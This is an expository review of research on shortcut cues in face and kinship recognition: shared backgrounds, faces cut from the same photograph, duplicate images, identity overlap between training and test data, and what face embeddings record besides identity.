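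Wolf and colleagues tested this on 5,000 pairs of YouTube videos, half of which showed the same person in both videos. Taking the smallest distance between any two frames gave 65.7% accuracy. Their method gave 76.4% with the same description of the frames, and using all the frames of other people, not just the matching ones, gave worse results. So part of the difficulty came from similarities unrelated to identity, and a well-chosen set of other people's frames helped to discount them.

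The method did not remove the problem. The same-person pairs it was most confident about were videos from the same scene, and blur, hats and changes of light could still cause errors. Two videos from one scene may also show the face at the same angle and with the same expression, which makes them easy to match for legitimate reasons. But such pairs are a poor benchmark for whether a system could recognise the person elsewhere. Two faces cut from a single photograph share even more of these conditions.

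### Swapping faces in front of a neural network

Nirkin, Masi and colleagues (2017), in *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception*, repeated the old cut-and-paste experiment on a much larger scale with a deep neural network, ResFace101. They wrote software that transfers a face from one photograph to another and blends it in, and applied it to the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. They altered one photograph in each pair, then repeated the test with the other photograph altered instead, and averaged the two results.

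One version of the test kept the surroundings and replaced the face with a randomly chosen stranger's. The correct answer was still the one for the original photographs, so only the surroundings could help. Another version moved the original face into a stranger's photograph. The researchers ran both tests with several versions of the software. The simplest used a generic 3D head shape, and the most elaborate fitted the shape to each face and cut precisely along its visible edges.

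| Altered photograph | Simplest swap | Most elaborate swap |
|---|---|---|
| Original surroundings, stranger's face | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| Original face, stranger's surroundings | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Face from another photograph of the same person | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The network scored 98.1% on unaltered photographs. In both columns, it did far better with the right face in the wrong surroundings than with the wrong face in the right surroundings. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for the statistical recognisers. But the surroundings still affected the network's score. A network that used only the face should score about 50% when the picture contains a stranger's face.

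It is less clear what the network used from the surroundings. Nirkin and colleagues count hair, skin tone and head shape as part of the context, so the 64.6% doesn't measure the influence of the background alone. Blending also adjusts the inserted face to the colours of its new picture, and the more elaborate software fits it more closely to the new head. Some of the rise from 64.6% to 72.9% may therefore come from the face region, which now looks a little more like the person it replaced. Likewise, the drop from 98.1% to 86.4% reflects both the new surroundings and the changes to the face. The last row shows that the swapping software does little harm when the two photographs show the same person, but it doesn't measure the harm when the two people look different, for example when a pale, narrow face is fitted onto a broad, dark head.

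### General vision models depend more on context

ResFace101 was trained on faces, but many companies now also use general vision models, trained on all kinds of pictures, to search and compare images that contain people. CLIP, for example, was trained to match pictures with their captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on pictures without labels, and SSCD was trained to find altered copies of an image. Each turns a picture into an embedding, as a face recognition network does.

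Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, measured how a wider crop affects the two types of model. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild at three crop sizes, from a tight 112 by 112 pixels to the full 250 by 250 picture, and compared all possible pairs, including more than 87 million impostor pairs. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that each model accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%.

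| Model | Tight crop | Wider crop | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 98.9% | 99.1% | 32.9% |
| AdaFace (face recognition) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 77.3% |
| OpenCLIP (general) | 65.0% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| CLIP (general) | 63.5% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
| BLIP2 (general) | 78.9% | 82.0% | 41.9% |

ArcFace and AdaFace do badly on the full picture but much better on tight crops, which Sony and colleagues attribute to the networks' training on such crops. The size of the drop also depends on the training data. On the full picture, AdaFace accepted 77.3% of genuine pairs when trained on 12 million images, but only 56.2% when trained on 4 million. These figures don't show whether the background confused the networks or made strangers look alike. Either could lower acceptance, because if a few impostor pairs with similar backgrounds score very high, the threshold has to rise to keep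 false matches at 0.01%, and more genuine pairs then fall below it.

OpenCLIP and CLIP improved with each wider view. Some of the improvement may come from ears and hair, which the wider view includes. Some may come from the shared backgrounds and events that Kumar and colleagues found in the same benchmark, and that part would disappear if the two photographs came from different occasions. BLIP2 improved with the first wider view but did much worse with the second, so more context doesn't help every general model.

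George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried to separate the contributions of face and context directly. They work at Persona, an identity verification company, and wanted to know whether businesses can use general encoders for tasks such as finding duplicate images without in effect running face recognition. They cropped each photograph so that the face filled about a third of it, because hiding the face removes more of a close-up than of a wide shot. They then defined three measures.

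The *face importance index* compares the effect of hiding the face with that of hiding an equal area next to it. Let $s$ be the similarity score of two photographs, $s_{\text{face}}$ the score after heavily blurring the face in both, and $s_{\text{bg}}$ the score after blurring a ring of the same area around each face. Then

$$\text{FII} = (s - s_{\text{face}}) - (s - s_{\text{bg}})$$

averaged over many pairs. Suppose a pair scores 0.60, and blurring the faces lowers this to 0.15 while blurring the rings lowers it only to 0.55. The index is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, and the face matters far more than the ring. An index near zero means that both matter about equally per unit of area. The ring begins at the edge of the face, so it will often cover hair, ears and neck before it reaches any wall.

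The other two measures use sets of three photographs. The query $q$ shows a person. The second photograph, $p$, shows the same person somewhere else. The third, $c$, is the query itself with a different person's face swapped in. The *context preference index* is the share of such sets in which the encoder finds the stranger in the same setting at least as similar to the query as the same person elsewhere:

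$$\text{CPI}(\sigma) = \text{share of sets with } \cos(q, c) \geq \cos(q, p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the blur the researchers apply to the face in all three pictures. Raising it step by step let them see how quickly an encoder comes to rely on the context as the face becomes harder to make out.

For the *background revelation threshold*, they keep the face in the query fixed and gradually uncover the background around it. If $B$ is the uncovered fraction and $q_B$ the query at that stage, the threshold is

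$$B^* = \min\{B : \cos(q_B, c) \geq \cos(q_B, p)\}$$

A value near 0 means a stranger in the same setting becomes a closer match than the same person in a different setting when hardly any of the background is visible. A value near 1 means this happens only when nearly all of it is visible.

For the face recognition networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, the face importance index was positive and the revelation threshold was close to 1. For the general encoders, CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, the index was about zero and the threshold was close to 0. The researchers described the face recognition networks as face-dominant and the general encoders as context-dominant under the stress test.

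The stress test is harsh because, apart from the face, the third photograph is nearly a pixel-for-pixel copy of the query, with the same light, clothes and pose. Real impostors rarely match anyone so closely. SSCD is a tool for finding altered copies, so it ought to recognise a photograph in which somebody has replaced the face. The result is a fault only when someone uses the same score to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

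The context preference index also changed unexpectedly when George and colleagues removed from the general encoders' embeddings the directions that best distinguished people. The encoders became worse at verifying identity, as intended, but their preference moved away from the shared context and towards the same person. If the index measured only how much an encoder relies on identity, it should have moved the other way. One possible reason is that the researchers found those directions by averaging each person's photographs, which also captures the clothes and settings in which that person usually appears.

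A separate test by George and colleagues doesn't depend on swapped faces. They trained a simple linear layer on each encoder's embeddings to bring out as much identity information as possible, and set thresholds for a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000. They then tested on photographs of 80 celebrities who were not in the training data. With one training photograph per person, the system accepted 93.7% of genuine pairs using ArcFace, 16.4% using CLIP and 4.5% using DINOv2. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test had only about 6,400 impostor pairs, so a single false match amounts to 1.6 in 10,000, but the gap between ArcFace and the other two encoders is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

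### Using a general model to compare faces

Someone who compares whole photographs with CLIP may therefore be measuring largely whether the photographs were taken in the same place. Photographs of two strangers at the same reception desk could score higher than photographs of one person at the desk and at home. The same method would appear to work well in a collection where every customer uploads pictures from their own living room. Cropping tightly removes much of the room, but Sony and colleagues found that the general models then accept far fewer genuine pairs than a face recognition network does.

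The same weakness appears with objects other than faces. *NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) used image generators to place a similar but different object on exactly the same background as a reference picture. An encoder passed only if it rated the original object in new surroundings as closer to the reference than these look-alikes. CLIP passed in 10.3% of cases, DINOv2 in 20.4% and SigLIP2, another encoder trained on pictures and text, in 30.7%. Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model that can answer questions about pictures, passed in 49.7%.

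Cvejic and colleagues then left SigLIP2 unchanged and trained a small layer on its output, with the look-alikes as negative examples. This raised the success rate to 99.2%. So SigLIP2 already extracted the details that distinguish the objects, but its ordinary similarity score gave them too little weight compared with the background. Replacing backgrounds in a face network's training images is based on a similar idea.

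Some developers instead instruct a model to ignore the background. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave pairs of face images to four open models that accept pictures and text, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 with a justification. Their instructions recommended using features such as the eyes, nose and jawline and ignoring background and clothing. This is a reasonable precaution, but the background is still part of the input, and a justification that mentions only facial features doesn't prove that the background had no effect on the score. To check, one could give the model pictures of two different people in front of the same wall, replace the wall in one picture, and see whether the score falls.

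## Can a model use the fact that two faces come from the same photograph?

Kinship verification is the task of deciding from two face images whether the people in them are close relatives, most often a parent and child. Researchers hope it will help sort family albums, find missing children and reunite refugee families. A kinship system compares two faces much as a face recognition system does, but the right answers differ. Wu, Feng and colleagues note in *Facial Kinship Verification* (2022), a review of the field, that a mother and her daughter should count as a match for kinship but not for face recognition.

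### How a family photograph gives the answer away

Dataset builders can easily collect pictures of relatives by cutting their faces out of family photographs. They can then make unrelated pairs by combining a parent from one photograph with a child from another. A model trained on such data can get the right answers by detecting whether both faces come from the same photograph, without recognising any family resemblance.

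*From Same Photo* (Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) lists the clues that two faces come from one photograph. The faces share lighting, colour tone, contrast, blur, resolution and camera noise. If the two crops overlap, they also share some background. Both faces in an old photograph have the look of its decade. The age difference is also a clue, because a parent and child photographed together differ by the parent's age at the child's birth, while in a random pairing from two photographs the "child" may look older than the "parent".

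Relatives pose together more often than strangers do, so the correlation between sharing a photograph and being related is partly world-induced. It is also partly sampling-induced, because the way dataset builders make the unrelated pairs strengthens it.

### A warning based on average colour

For years, the most popular kinship benchmarks were KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, which contain 533 and 1,000 related pairs of public figures and their parents or children. *Comments on the “Kinship Face in the Wild” Data Sets* (Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid, 2016) warned that most of the related pairs came from the same photographs. To show how much this mattered, Bordallo Lopez and colleagues compared only the average colour of the two images in each pair.

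One method for matching children to their parents uses the Lab colour space, which describes each pixel by its lightness and two colour values, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. The method averages the two colour values over each image and measures the distance between the averages. Suppose a child's picture averages (12, 18), the parent's (13, 17) and a stranger's (6, 25). The distance is 1.4 to the parent and 9.2 to the stranger, so the method picks the parent. It needs no training and ignores the shape of facial features, yet it was about as accurate as the best methods of the time.

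Relatives also tend to have similar skin colour, so some of this accuracy may be legitimate. Bordallo Lopez and colleagues still recommended that researchers stop using the two datasets unless they had a compelling reason.

### Training a network to detect a shared photograph

Dawson and colleagues tested the suspicion more directly. They built a detector to judge whether two faces come from the same photograph, using pictures of people who were unlikely to be related, and then tried it on kinship datasets.

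The researchers searched the web with 125 phrases such as "business meeting" and "school students" and downloaded 76,450 images. They kept the 24,827 in which a face detector found at least two faces of 50 by 50 pixels or more. These photographs contained 145,618 faces, which gave 914,517 pairs from the same photograph. To make an equal number of pairs from different photographs, the researchers replaced one face in each pair with a face from another picture.

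VGG-M-Face, an existing face recognition network, turned each face into a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers kept this network's settings fixed and trained only new layers on top of it. The new layers shortened the two faces' lists, joined them and calculated the probability that both faces came from the same photograph.

On 323,236 new pairs, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 98.09%, which means it scores a randomly chosen same-photograph pair higher than a randomly chosen different-photograph pair about 98% of the time. Its equal error rate was 6.97%, so at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it misclassified about 7% of each type of pair.

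The researchers then used the detector's score as a kinship score on five datasets, without training the network further. For each dataset, they used the kinship labels on four fifths of the test pairs to find the best threshold, measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results over all five splits. They also used the crop size that worked best on each dataset. These choices may have raised the scores a little, but the detector couldn't have learned to recognise family resemblance from them.

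| Dataset | Same-photograph detector | Human judges | Median published method | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinFaceW-I | 76.8% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2% | 74.0% | 82.8% | 97.1% |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7% | 67.2% | 79.0% | 94.4% |
| TSKinFace (both parents and a child) | 88.6% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Families in the Wild | 58.6% | not given | 68.8% | 74.9% |

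On KinFaceW-II, the detector beat most methods designed to recognise relatives. It did much worse on Families in the Wild, a far larger collection, where it was only somewhat better than guessing.

The table's comparison with people is less certain than it looks. For KinFaceW-II, Wu, Feng and colleagues list human scores between 76.8% and 86.6%, depending on the relationship, all above the 74.0% in the table. They add that judges in most such experiments could use prior knowledge, for example by recognising a celebrity. For Families in the Wild, judges were asked to skip people they knew, and their accuracy was 57.5%, about the same as the detector's.

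### What a matching score proves

The result shows that the dataset permits a shortcut, which is the first of the three claims about shortcuts. A score of 90% on KinFaceW-II is poor evidence that a method recognises relatives, because a detector of shared photographs can get the same score.

The detector's results don't establish that the published methods relied on shared photographs, although Dawson and colleagues consider this likely for deep networks. Any two methods that each get 90% of the pairs right must agree on at least 80% of them, whatever they rely on. The best published method reached 97.1%, so it must have used something that the detector missed. That could be family resemblance or subtler traces of a shared photograph, which a method trained on KinFaceW-II had a better chance to learn.

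Comparing the two KinFaceW datasets gives some further evidence. Dawson and colleagues report that KinFaceW-II has more pairs from shared photographs than KinFaceW-I, and Wu, Feng and colleagues describe the KinFaceW-I pairs as coming from different photographs. A deep network called DSMM scored 82.4% on KinFaceW-I and 93.0% on KinFaceW-II, as one would expect if it used shared photographs as a cue. But KinFaceW-II is also larger, which helps a network learn, and not every method does better on it. An older method based on selecting facial features scored 89.1% on KinFaceW-I and 82.8% on KinFaceW-II.

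There is also some doubt about what the detector learned. People in a school or team photograph are probably more alike in age and ancestry than people from two random photographs. The detector may have learned to use these similarities, so some of the 90.2% may come from the faces and not from light or tone. Shared ancestry would also help it pick out relatives. Any kinship method could be tested directly by giving it unrelated people from one photograph and checking whether it classifies them as relatives.

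### Kinship research after the warnings

Some researchers accepted the criticism. Yosi Keller of Bar-Ilan University, who develops kinship algorithms, told Communications of the ACM that algorithms had simply learned to spot crops from the same image, and that this had biased his own group's work too. The magazine described Families in the Wild as the new standard and free of the group-photograph problem.

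The second description is too generous. *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (Robinson, Shao and Fu, 2020) lists about 33,000 faces from 13,000 photographs for this dataset, so many of the faces must share a photograph. The detector's 58.6% also suggests that the cue is weak but still present. But the benchmark is clearly harder to solve with this shortcut, and published accuracy is lower, with a best result of 79.3% in the 2022 review, compared with 93.0% for DSMM on KinFaceW-II.

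The old datasets remained in use. *Kinship Representation Learning with Face Componential Relation* (2023) used both KinFaceW datasets as benchmarks alongside Families in the Wild. *KFC* (2023) merged six kinship datasets. It kept KinFaceW, even though it is easy to classify, on the grounds that people will crop faces from the same photo in practice.

A shared photograph can't help a model find the relatives among ten guests in a wedding photograph, because all 45 possible pairs come from that photograph. A model that relied on this cue would classify all the guests as relatives. Training data for this use would need unrelated pairs from shared photographs as well as related ones. Dawson and colleagues recommend that dataset builders run a same-photograph detector on their pairs, and either remove the cue or make it equally common among related and unrelated pairs.

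*Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) uses speech instead of faces. A similar problem could arise if relatives speak in the same recording and strangers in different ones, since a model could then compare the room and the microphone instead of the voices.

### A shared photograph can also mean two different people

In kinship datasets, a shared photograph suggests that two people are related, but in one dataset for telling twins apart, it meant that the faces belonged to different people. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this older dataset, FGFV, which has 455 same-person pairs and 455 pairs of twins. The two images of one person always came from different photographs, while the two twins always came from the same one. A classifier could therefore have solved the whole test by answering "different people" whenever the faces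 shared a photograph.

The cue was perfectly correlated with the answer on that dataset, but the best classifier reached only about 72% accuracy, so it can't have fully used the cue. It relied on simple descriptions of edges and texture, which may not have captured the shared source well. Zang and colleagues' own test set covers 80 pairs of celebrity twins, with at least 12 different images of each twin, and current face recognition networks classify more than 76% of its image pairs correctly.

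In ordinary face recognition, two faces from one group picture should belong to different people, because a person normally appears only once in a photograph. But training pictures of one person often come from the same event or photo session, so a network may learn that a shared source makes a match more likely. It would then give two colleagues in the same photograph too high a match score.

Dawson and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens, but they showed that the 4,096 numbers from a frozen face recognition network contain a lot of information about the source photograph, even though its developers trained it only to recognise people. This is evidence for the second claim, that a model's code contains the cue. But the numbers came from an inner layer, not a final embedding, and the detector needed several new layers and more than half a million same-photograph pairs to learn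 from them. A cosine score has no extra layers, so it may respond much less to the shared source. Other experiments have inferred an image's origin from final embeddings.

### Near-duplicates and pictures from one event

A face recognition dataset may also contain the same picture twice. *Double Trouble?* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2024) searched five datasets for identical and nearly identical images by comparing short codes computed from each picture, which change little when somebody resizes or recompresses it. The search found 12 such images among the 13,233 in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and 885,476 among about 6.5 million, or 14%, in C-MS-Celeb, a cleaned version of a large collection of celebrity photographs.

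Most copies of the same photograph carried the same person's name. A test that uses two of these copies as a genuine pair treats one photograph as two. Other copies carried different people's names, which creates false impostor pairs and would teach a network to represent two copies of one picture as different faces.

Removing the duplicates changed error rates only slightly in most of Schlett and colleagues' tests, and not always in the same direction. However, they formed genuine pairs by combining each image with the next one in the person's list, so two copies were compared only if they were adjacent in the list. A benchmark that uses all possible pairs could be affected more.

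Duplicates in the training data seem to matter little for accuracy. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates from MS1MV3, another cleaned version of the celebrity collection, and trained a network on the rest. The near-duplicates made up 15.44% of the 5.2 million images. Average accuracy rose from 97.20% to 97.27%, whereas removing the same number of images from each person at random gave 97.18%. The network also needed about a quarter fewer training steps to match the original result. The researchers didn't test whether the network relied less on shared sources.

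Pictures from one event are harder to find than duplicates, because they may differ in pose and expression while sharing lighting, make-up and camera. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, suggest how much such similarity could matter. They tested a network on 150,000 people from a web collection, with four images of each. At a false match rate of one in a million, the network missed 18.52% of genuine pairs when they chose the four images at random, and 0.85% when they took the first four in each person's folder.

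The threshold was nearly the same in both tests, but the average cosine of the genuine pairs rose from 0.601 to 0.772. Dai and colleagues say this is because the first images of a person are more alike. They didn't determine why, and the images might show the same event, or just the same age and a similar pose. The choice of pictures changed the error rate 22-fold, even though the network and the people were the same.

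### People who appear in both training and test data

A test can't reveal that a network has memorised its training faces if the same people appear in the test. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, checked whether MS1MV2, a widely used training set, includes people from the test set Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used a face recognition network to find the closest training images for each test image, and human annotators then checked the pairs. The training set contained 2,009 (47%) of the people in the test set, and duplicates or near-duplicates of 384 test images.

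To measure the effect, they trained six kinds of network on two versions of MS1MV2 with almost equal numbers of people, one with the people from the test set and one without them. On the original benchmark, the average difference in accuracy was less than 0.01 percentage points, because nearly every answer was right. The difference was about 0.6 points when the test faces had artificial masks and about 1 point when the images contained noise designed to mislead the networks.

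Dai and colleagues argue that such averages hide a much larger effect at the strict thresholds real systems use. They tested a network trained on WebFace42M, which has 42 million images of about 2 million people. The test used people from MS1MV3, 89% of whom also seemed to be in the training data. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that the network missed before and after the researchers removed the overlapping people and any remaining duplicates.

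| False match rate | Everyone | Without the overlapping people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Much of the increase in the last row comes from the threshold. Training teaches the network to tell the people in the training set apart, so impostor pairs among them rarely get high scores, and a threshold of 0.34 is enough to keep false matches to one in a million. For the remaining people, the threshold must be 0.53. At 0.34, the network would have missed 4.72% of their genuine pairs instead of 19.14%, but it would also have accepted more impostor pairs.

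Removing the same number of people at random had almost no effect, so the smaller size of the test doesn't explain the result. But people missing from a collection of 2 million celebrities may also be less famous and have fewer good photographs, which could make them harder to recognise. Random removal can't rule this out. Running the same comparison on a network trained on neither collection would show how much of the increase is due to the overlap.

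The overlap in ordinary benchmarks is smaller, but it can remain even after attempts to remove it. The WebFace42M team reported removing people who also appear in IJB-C, a standard benchmark of about 3,500 people. Dai and colleagues still flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C as present in the training data. After checking a sample by eye, they estimated the true share at about 10%.

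## What does a face embedding record besides identity?

The detector of shared photographs used numbers from inner layers, but face recognition systems compare final embeddings. Researchers have found that final embeddings also contain information about head angle, lighting, beards and glasses, though much of it may have little effect on the similarity score.

### How a probe classifier works

To find out whether embeddings contain information about glasses, a researcher takes a finished network and leaves its settings unchanged. The network turns several thousand photographs into embeddings, and someone labels each photograph "glasses" or "no glasses". The researcher then trains a probe classifier on the embeddings and labels, without the photographs. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

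$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{512}x_{512} + b$$

It answers "glasses" if $z$ is positive. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the third was usually about 0.3 with glasses and 0.1 without. Training might then produce weights of 0, 0 and 1, with $b = -0.2$. A new photograph with the embedding (0.50, 0.82, 0.28) gives $z = 0.08$, so the probe classifies the photograph as "glasses".

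The test photographs should show people who were not in the training photographs. If a singer wears glasses in every picture, a probe trained on some of those pictures could classify the others correctly from the singer's identity alone. Researchers should also compare the probe's accuracy with chance. If 95% of the test photographs show no glasses, a probe that always answers "no glasses" is right 95% of the time. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on photographs with and without glasses, which is 50% for such a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes another check, which is to train the same probe on random labels. A probe that does nearly as well on these as on the real labels is probably memorising its examples.

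### Head angle, lighting and the source of a picture

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, trained linear probes on the embeddings of two early deep networks, one with 320 numbers and the other with 512. They used 24,502 still photographs and video frames of 500 people. They trained the probes on 18,000 randomly chosen images, tested them on the other 6,502, and averaged the results of 20 such splits.

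The probes estimated the head's sideways rotation to within 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 degrees for the other. They distinguished stills from video frames with 87.1% and 93.3% accuracy, perhaps by using image quality, since the stills usually had better light and higher resolution. They also distinguished level faces from faces looking up or down, with 77.0% and 71.5% accuracy. But most of the faces were level, so a probe that always predicted "level" would have been right more than half the time.

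The random split put pictures of the same people into both the training and test sets. A probe could therefore do well on someone who appeared mostly in videos just by recognising that person. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) removed this weakness for head angle in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. They trained a probe on photographs of 3,231 people, tested it on 300 others, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. With a newer network, the error in predicted head angle was 7.35 degrees.

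In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) used 3D laser scans of 140 heads so that they could change the light and keep everything else the same, which photographs from the web don't allow. They rendered each head from five angles, between frontal and 60 degrees, under ambient light and under a spotlight. They gave the 1,400 pictures to a network trained on 5.7 million ordinary images. A linear probe identified the lighting with 95.21% accuracy, against 50% by chance. It predicted the angle with an average error of 6.34 degrees, against 17 degrees for always answering "30 degrees".

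Hill and colleagues also drew a flat map that places similar embeddings close together. It had a male and a female region, and within each region the pictures of one person formed a cluster. Each cluster split in two by lighting, and within each half the pictures lay in order of viewing angle. The network had kept information about light and angle, but had made the differences between people larger.

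For pictures of the same person, the cosine similarity scores formed separate peaks depending on whether the lighting or angle differed. For different people, such peaks appeared only when the researchers had morphed the faces at least halfway towards an average face. This suggests that, among different people, shared lighting or angle matters most when the faces have few distinctive features. But a shift of a few hundredths could push some pairs over a low threshold without producing a separate peak.

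An embedding can even record which dataset a picture comes from. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) studied four networks that recognise people by their whole bodies. The researchers pooled three datasets, trained a linear probe on half of the people, and tested it on the other half. All four networks' embeddings contained substantial information about the source dataset. The researchers don't know which properties the probe used, but suggest image quality, imaging conditions or the camera. The result may be weaker for face recognition, because body images include more of the surroundings than face crops.

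### Hair, beards and glasses

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested how well 113 attributes, from hair colour to nose shape, could be predicted from face embeddings. They used two face recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, and two datasets of celebrity and web photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They trained a small nonlinear neural network to predict the attributes, using 70% of the people, and tested it on the rest. The table gives its balanced accuracy for some of the attributes in CelebA, where 50% is chance.

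| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Glasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Blurry picture | 74.3% | 68.2% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |

Terhörst and colleagues called an attribute easily predictable if a probe predicted it with balanced accuracy above 90%. They found 39 such attributes, though several reached this accuracy only with FaceNet. Another 35 reached it only on the half of the photographs where the probe was most confident, and the remaining 39 did not reach it even there.

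The researchers were surprised that hair, beards and accessories were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or eyes, which should be more useful for recognising someone. The labels may explain part of the difference, because people will agree more often on whether someone wears a hat than on whether a nose is pointy, and a probe can't match inconsistent labels.

Lighting was hard to predict from the embeddings. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the balanced accuracy for harsh lighting was 76.0% with FaceNet and 61.3% with ArcFace. But the probe had only 113 training examples of harsh lighting. Hill and colleagues distinguished two kinds of lighting with 95% accuracy from another network's embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues themselves warn that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

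A probe may predict an attribute accurately by detecting a different one that is correlated with it. In CelebA, hardly any men wear lipstick. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs show women, 45 of the women wear lipstick and none of the men do. A probe that detects only sex and predicts lipstick for every woman is right about all 45 wearers and 40 of the 55 others. Its balanced accuracy is 86%, without any information about lips. The 91.4% that Terhörst and colleagues report for lipstick with ArcFace may therefore depend heavily on information about sex, for which they report 98.4%.

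### Reading and rendering embeddings with general models

Training a probe requires labels for every property of interest. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, avoided this by translating face embeddings into the embeddings of general models such as CLIP, which can already compare pictures with text. They gave the same photographs to a face recognition network and to CLIP. They then found the matrix $W$ that best predicts CLIP's embedding $c$ from the face embedding $a$:

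$$\tilde{c} = (a - \mu_a)W + \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_c$ are the average embeddings of the two models, and $\tilde{c}$ is the translation. The fit takes a few seconds and doesn't change either model.

The researchers then used the translated embeddings to search a collection of faces with descriptions such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", to produce pictures with an image generator, and to pick the best-fitting name from a list of 500 celebrities. None of the people in the celebrity photographs used for testing were in the data used to fit $W$. The table shows the results for AdaFace-ViT, the most successful of the four face recognition networks. A search score of 1 would mean that every face that fits a description ranked above every face that doesn't.

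| Task | Translated face embedding | General model's own embedding | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by description (CelebA) | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.202 |
| Attributes preserved in the generated picture | 82.7% | 87.3% | 62.6% |
| Correct name | 63.0% | 88.7% | 0.1% |

ArcFace embeddings led to the correct name in only 16.7% of cases, still far above chance. The generated pictures usually had the right hair, expression and sex, but were not recognisable as the same person. The average ArcFace cosine similarity between the AdaFace-ViT pictures and the originals was about 0.08, compared with 0.49 for pairs of photos of the same person in the same dataset.

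Because the translation is a fixed linear function, it can't add information about a particular person, but it can add what usually goes with a face. If most men in the fitting data wear ties, the predicted CLIP embedding for a man will be shifted towards ties, whether or not his photograph shows one. The image generator also fills in details that the embedding doesn't specify. A dark background in a generated picture is therefore poor evidence that the face embedding recorded one.

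### A readable property may hardly move the score

A probe can choose its weights to amplify a faint signal, whereas the cosine treats all 512 numbers alike. An invented case shows the difference. Each embedding has three numbers and length 1. The first two describe the face, and the third is $+\varepsilon$ in studio light and $-\varepsilon$ in daylight. If $I$ is the cosine of the face parts alone, the similarity score is

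$$S = (1-\varepsilon^2)\,I \pm \varepsilon^2$$

with a plus sign if the light is the same in both photographs and a minus sign if it differs. Take two strangers with $I = 0.20$ and a threshold of 0.23.

| $\varepsilon$ | Score in the same light | Score in different light | Accuracy of a probe for light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.272 | 0.092 | 100% |

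The probe only has to check whether the third number is positive, so it is always right. The light changes the score by 0.005 in the first row and by 0.18 in the last, where it causes a false match. Even the small effect, at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, changes some decisions, because pairs with a face similarity between about 0.228 and 0.233 match only if the light is the same. The number of errors depends on how many pairs lie in that range.

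Real embeddings can contain equally faint signals. In their 2020 study, Parde and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each of the 512 numbers came from differences between people and how much came from head angle. On average, identity accounted for 69.1% and head angle for 0.20%. The head angle figure is close to the one in the first row of the table, where the light accounts for $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of the embedding's squared length. A linear probe could still predict the angle from all 512 numbers, though it did no better than chance with 32 randomly chosen ones.

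The comparison is rough because the 0.20% includes only the shift in embeddings that is the same for everyone when they turn their heads. If turning moves different people's embeddings in different directions, it can lower the scores of genuine pairs without raising this figure.

Some directions in an embedding make decisions worse. Metz and colleagues removed the directions along which the body embeddings varied most. In nearly all their tests, searches then ranked the right person first more often, by close to 90% for some networks on one dataset. They didn't establish what those directions recorded, so the result doesn't show that the source dataset had been causing errors.

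### Measuring how attributes shape distances

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, examined the distances between embeddings directly, without a probe. For an attribute such as glasses, they took at most one photograph per person from each group, with and without glasses. They then compared the distances within a group with the distances between the groups. If glasses had no effect, the two sets of distances would look alike. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how much they differ:

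$$KS = \max_d \left|F_{\text{same}}(d) - F_{\text{different}}(d)\right|$$

$F_{\text{same}}(d)$ is the share of pairs from the same group whose distance is at most $d$, and $F_{\text{different}}(d)$ is the same share for pairs from different groups. If the gap is widest at a distance of 0.9, where the shares are 30% and 20%, the statistic is 0.10.

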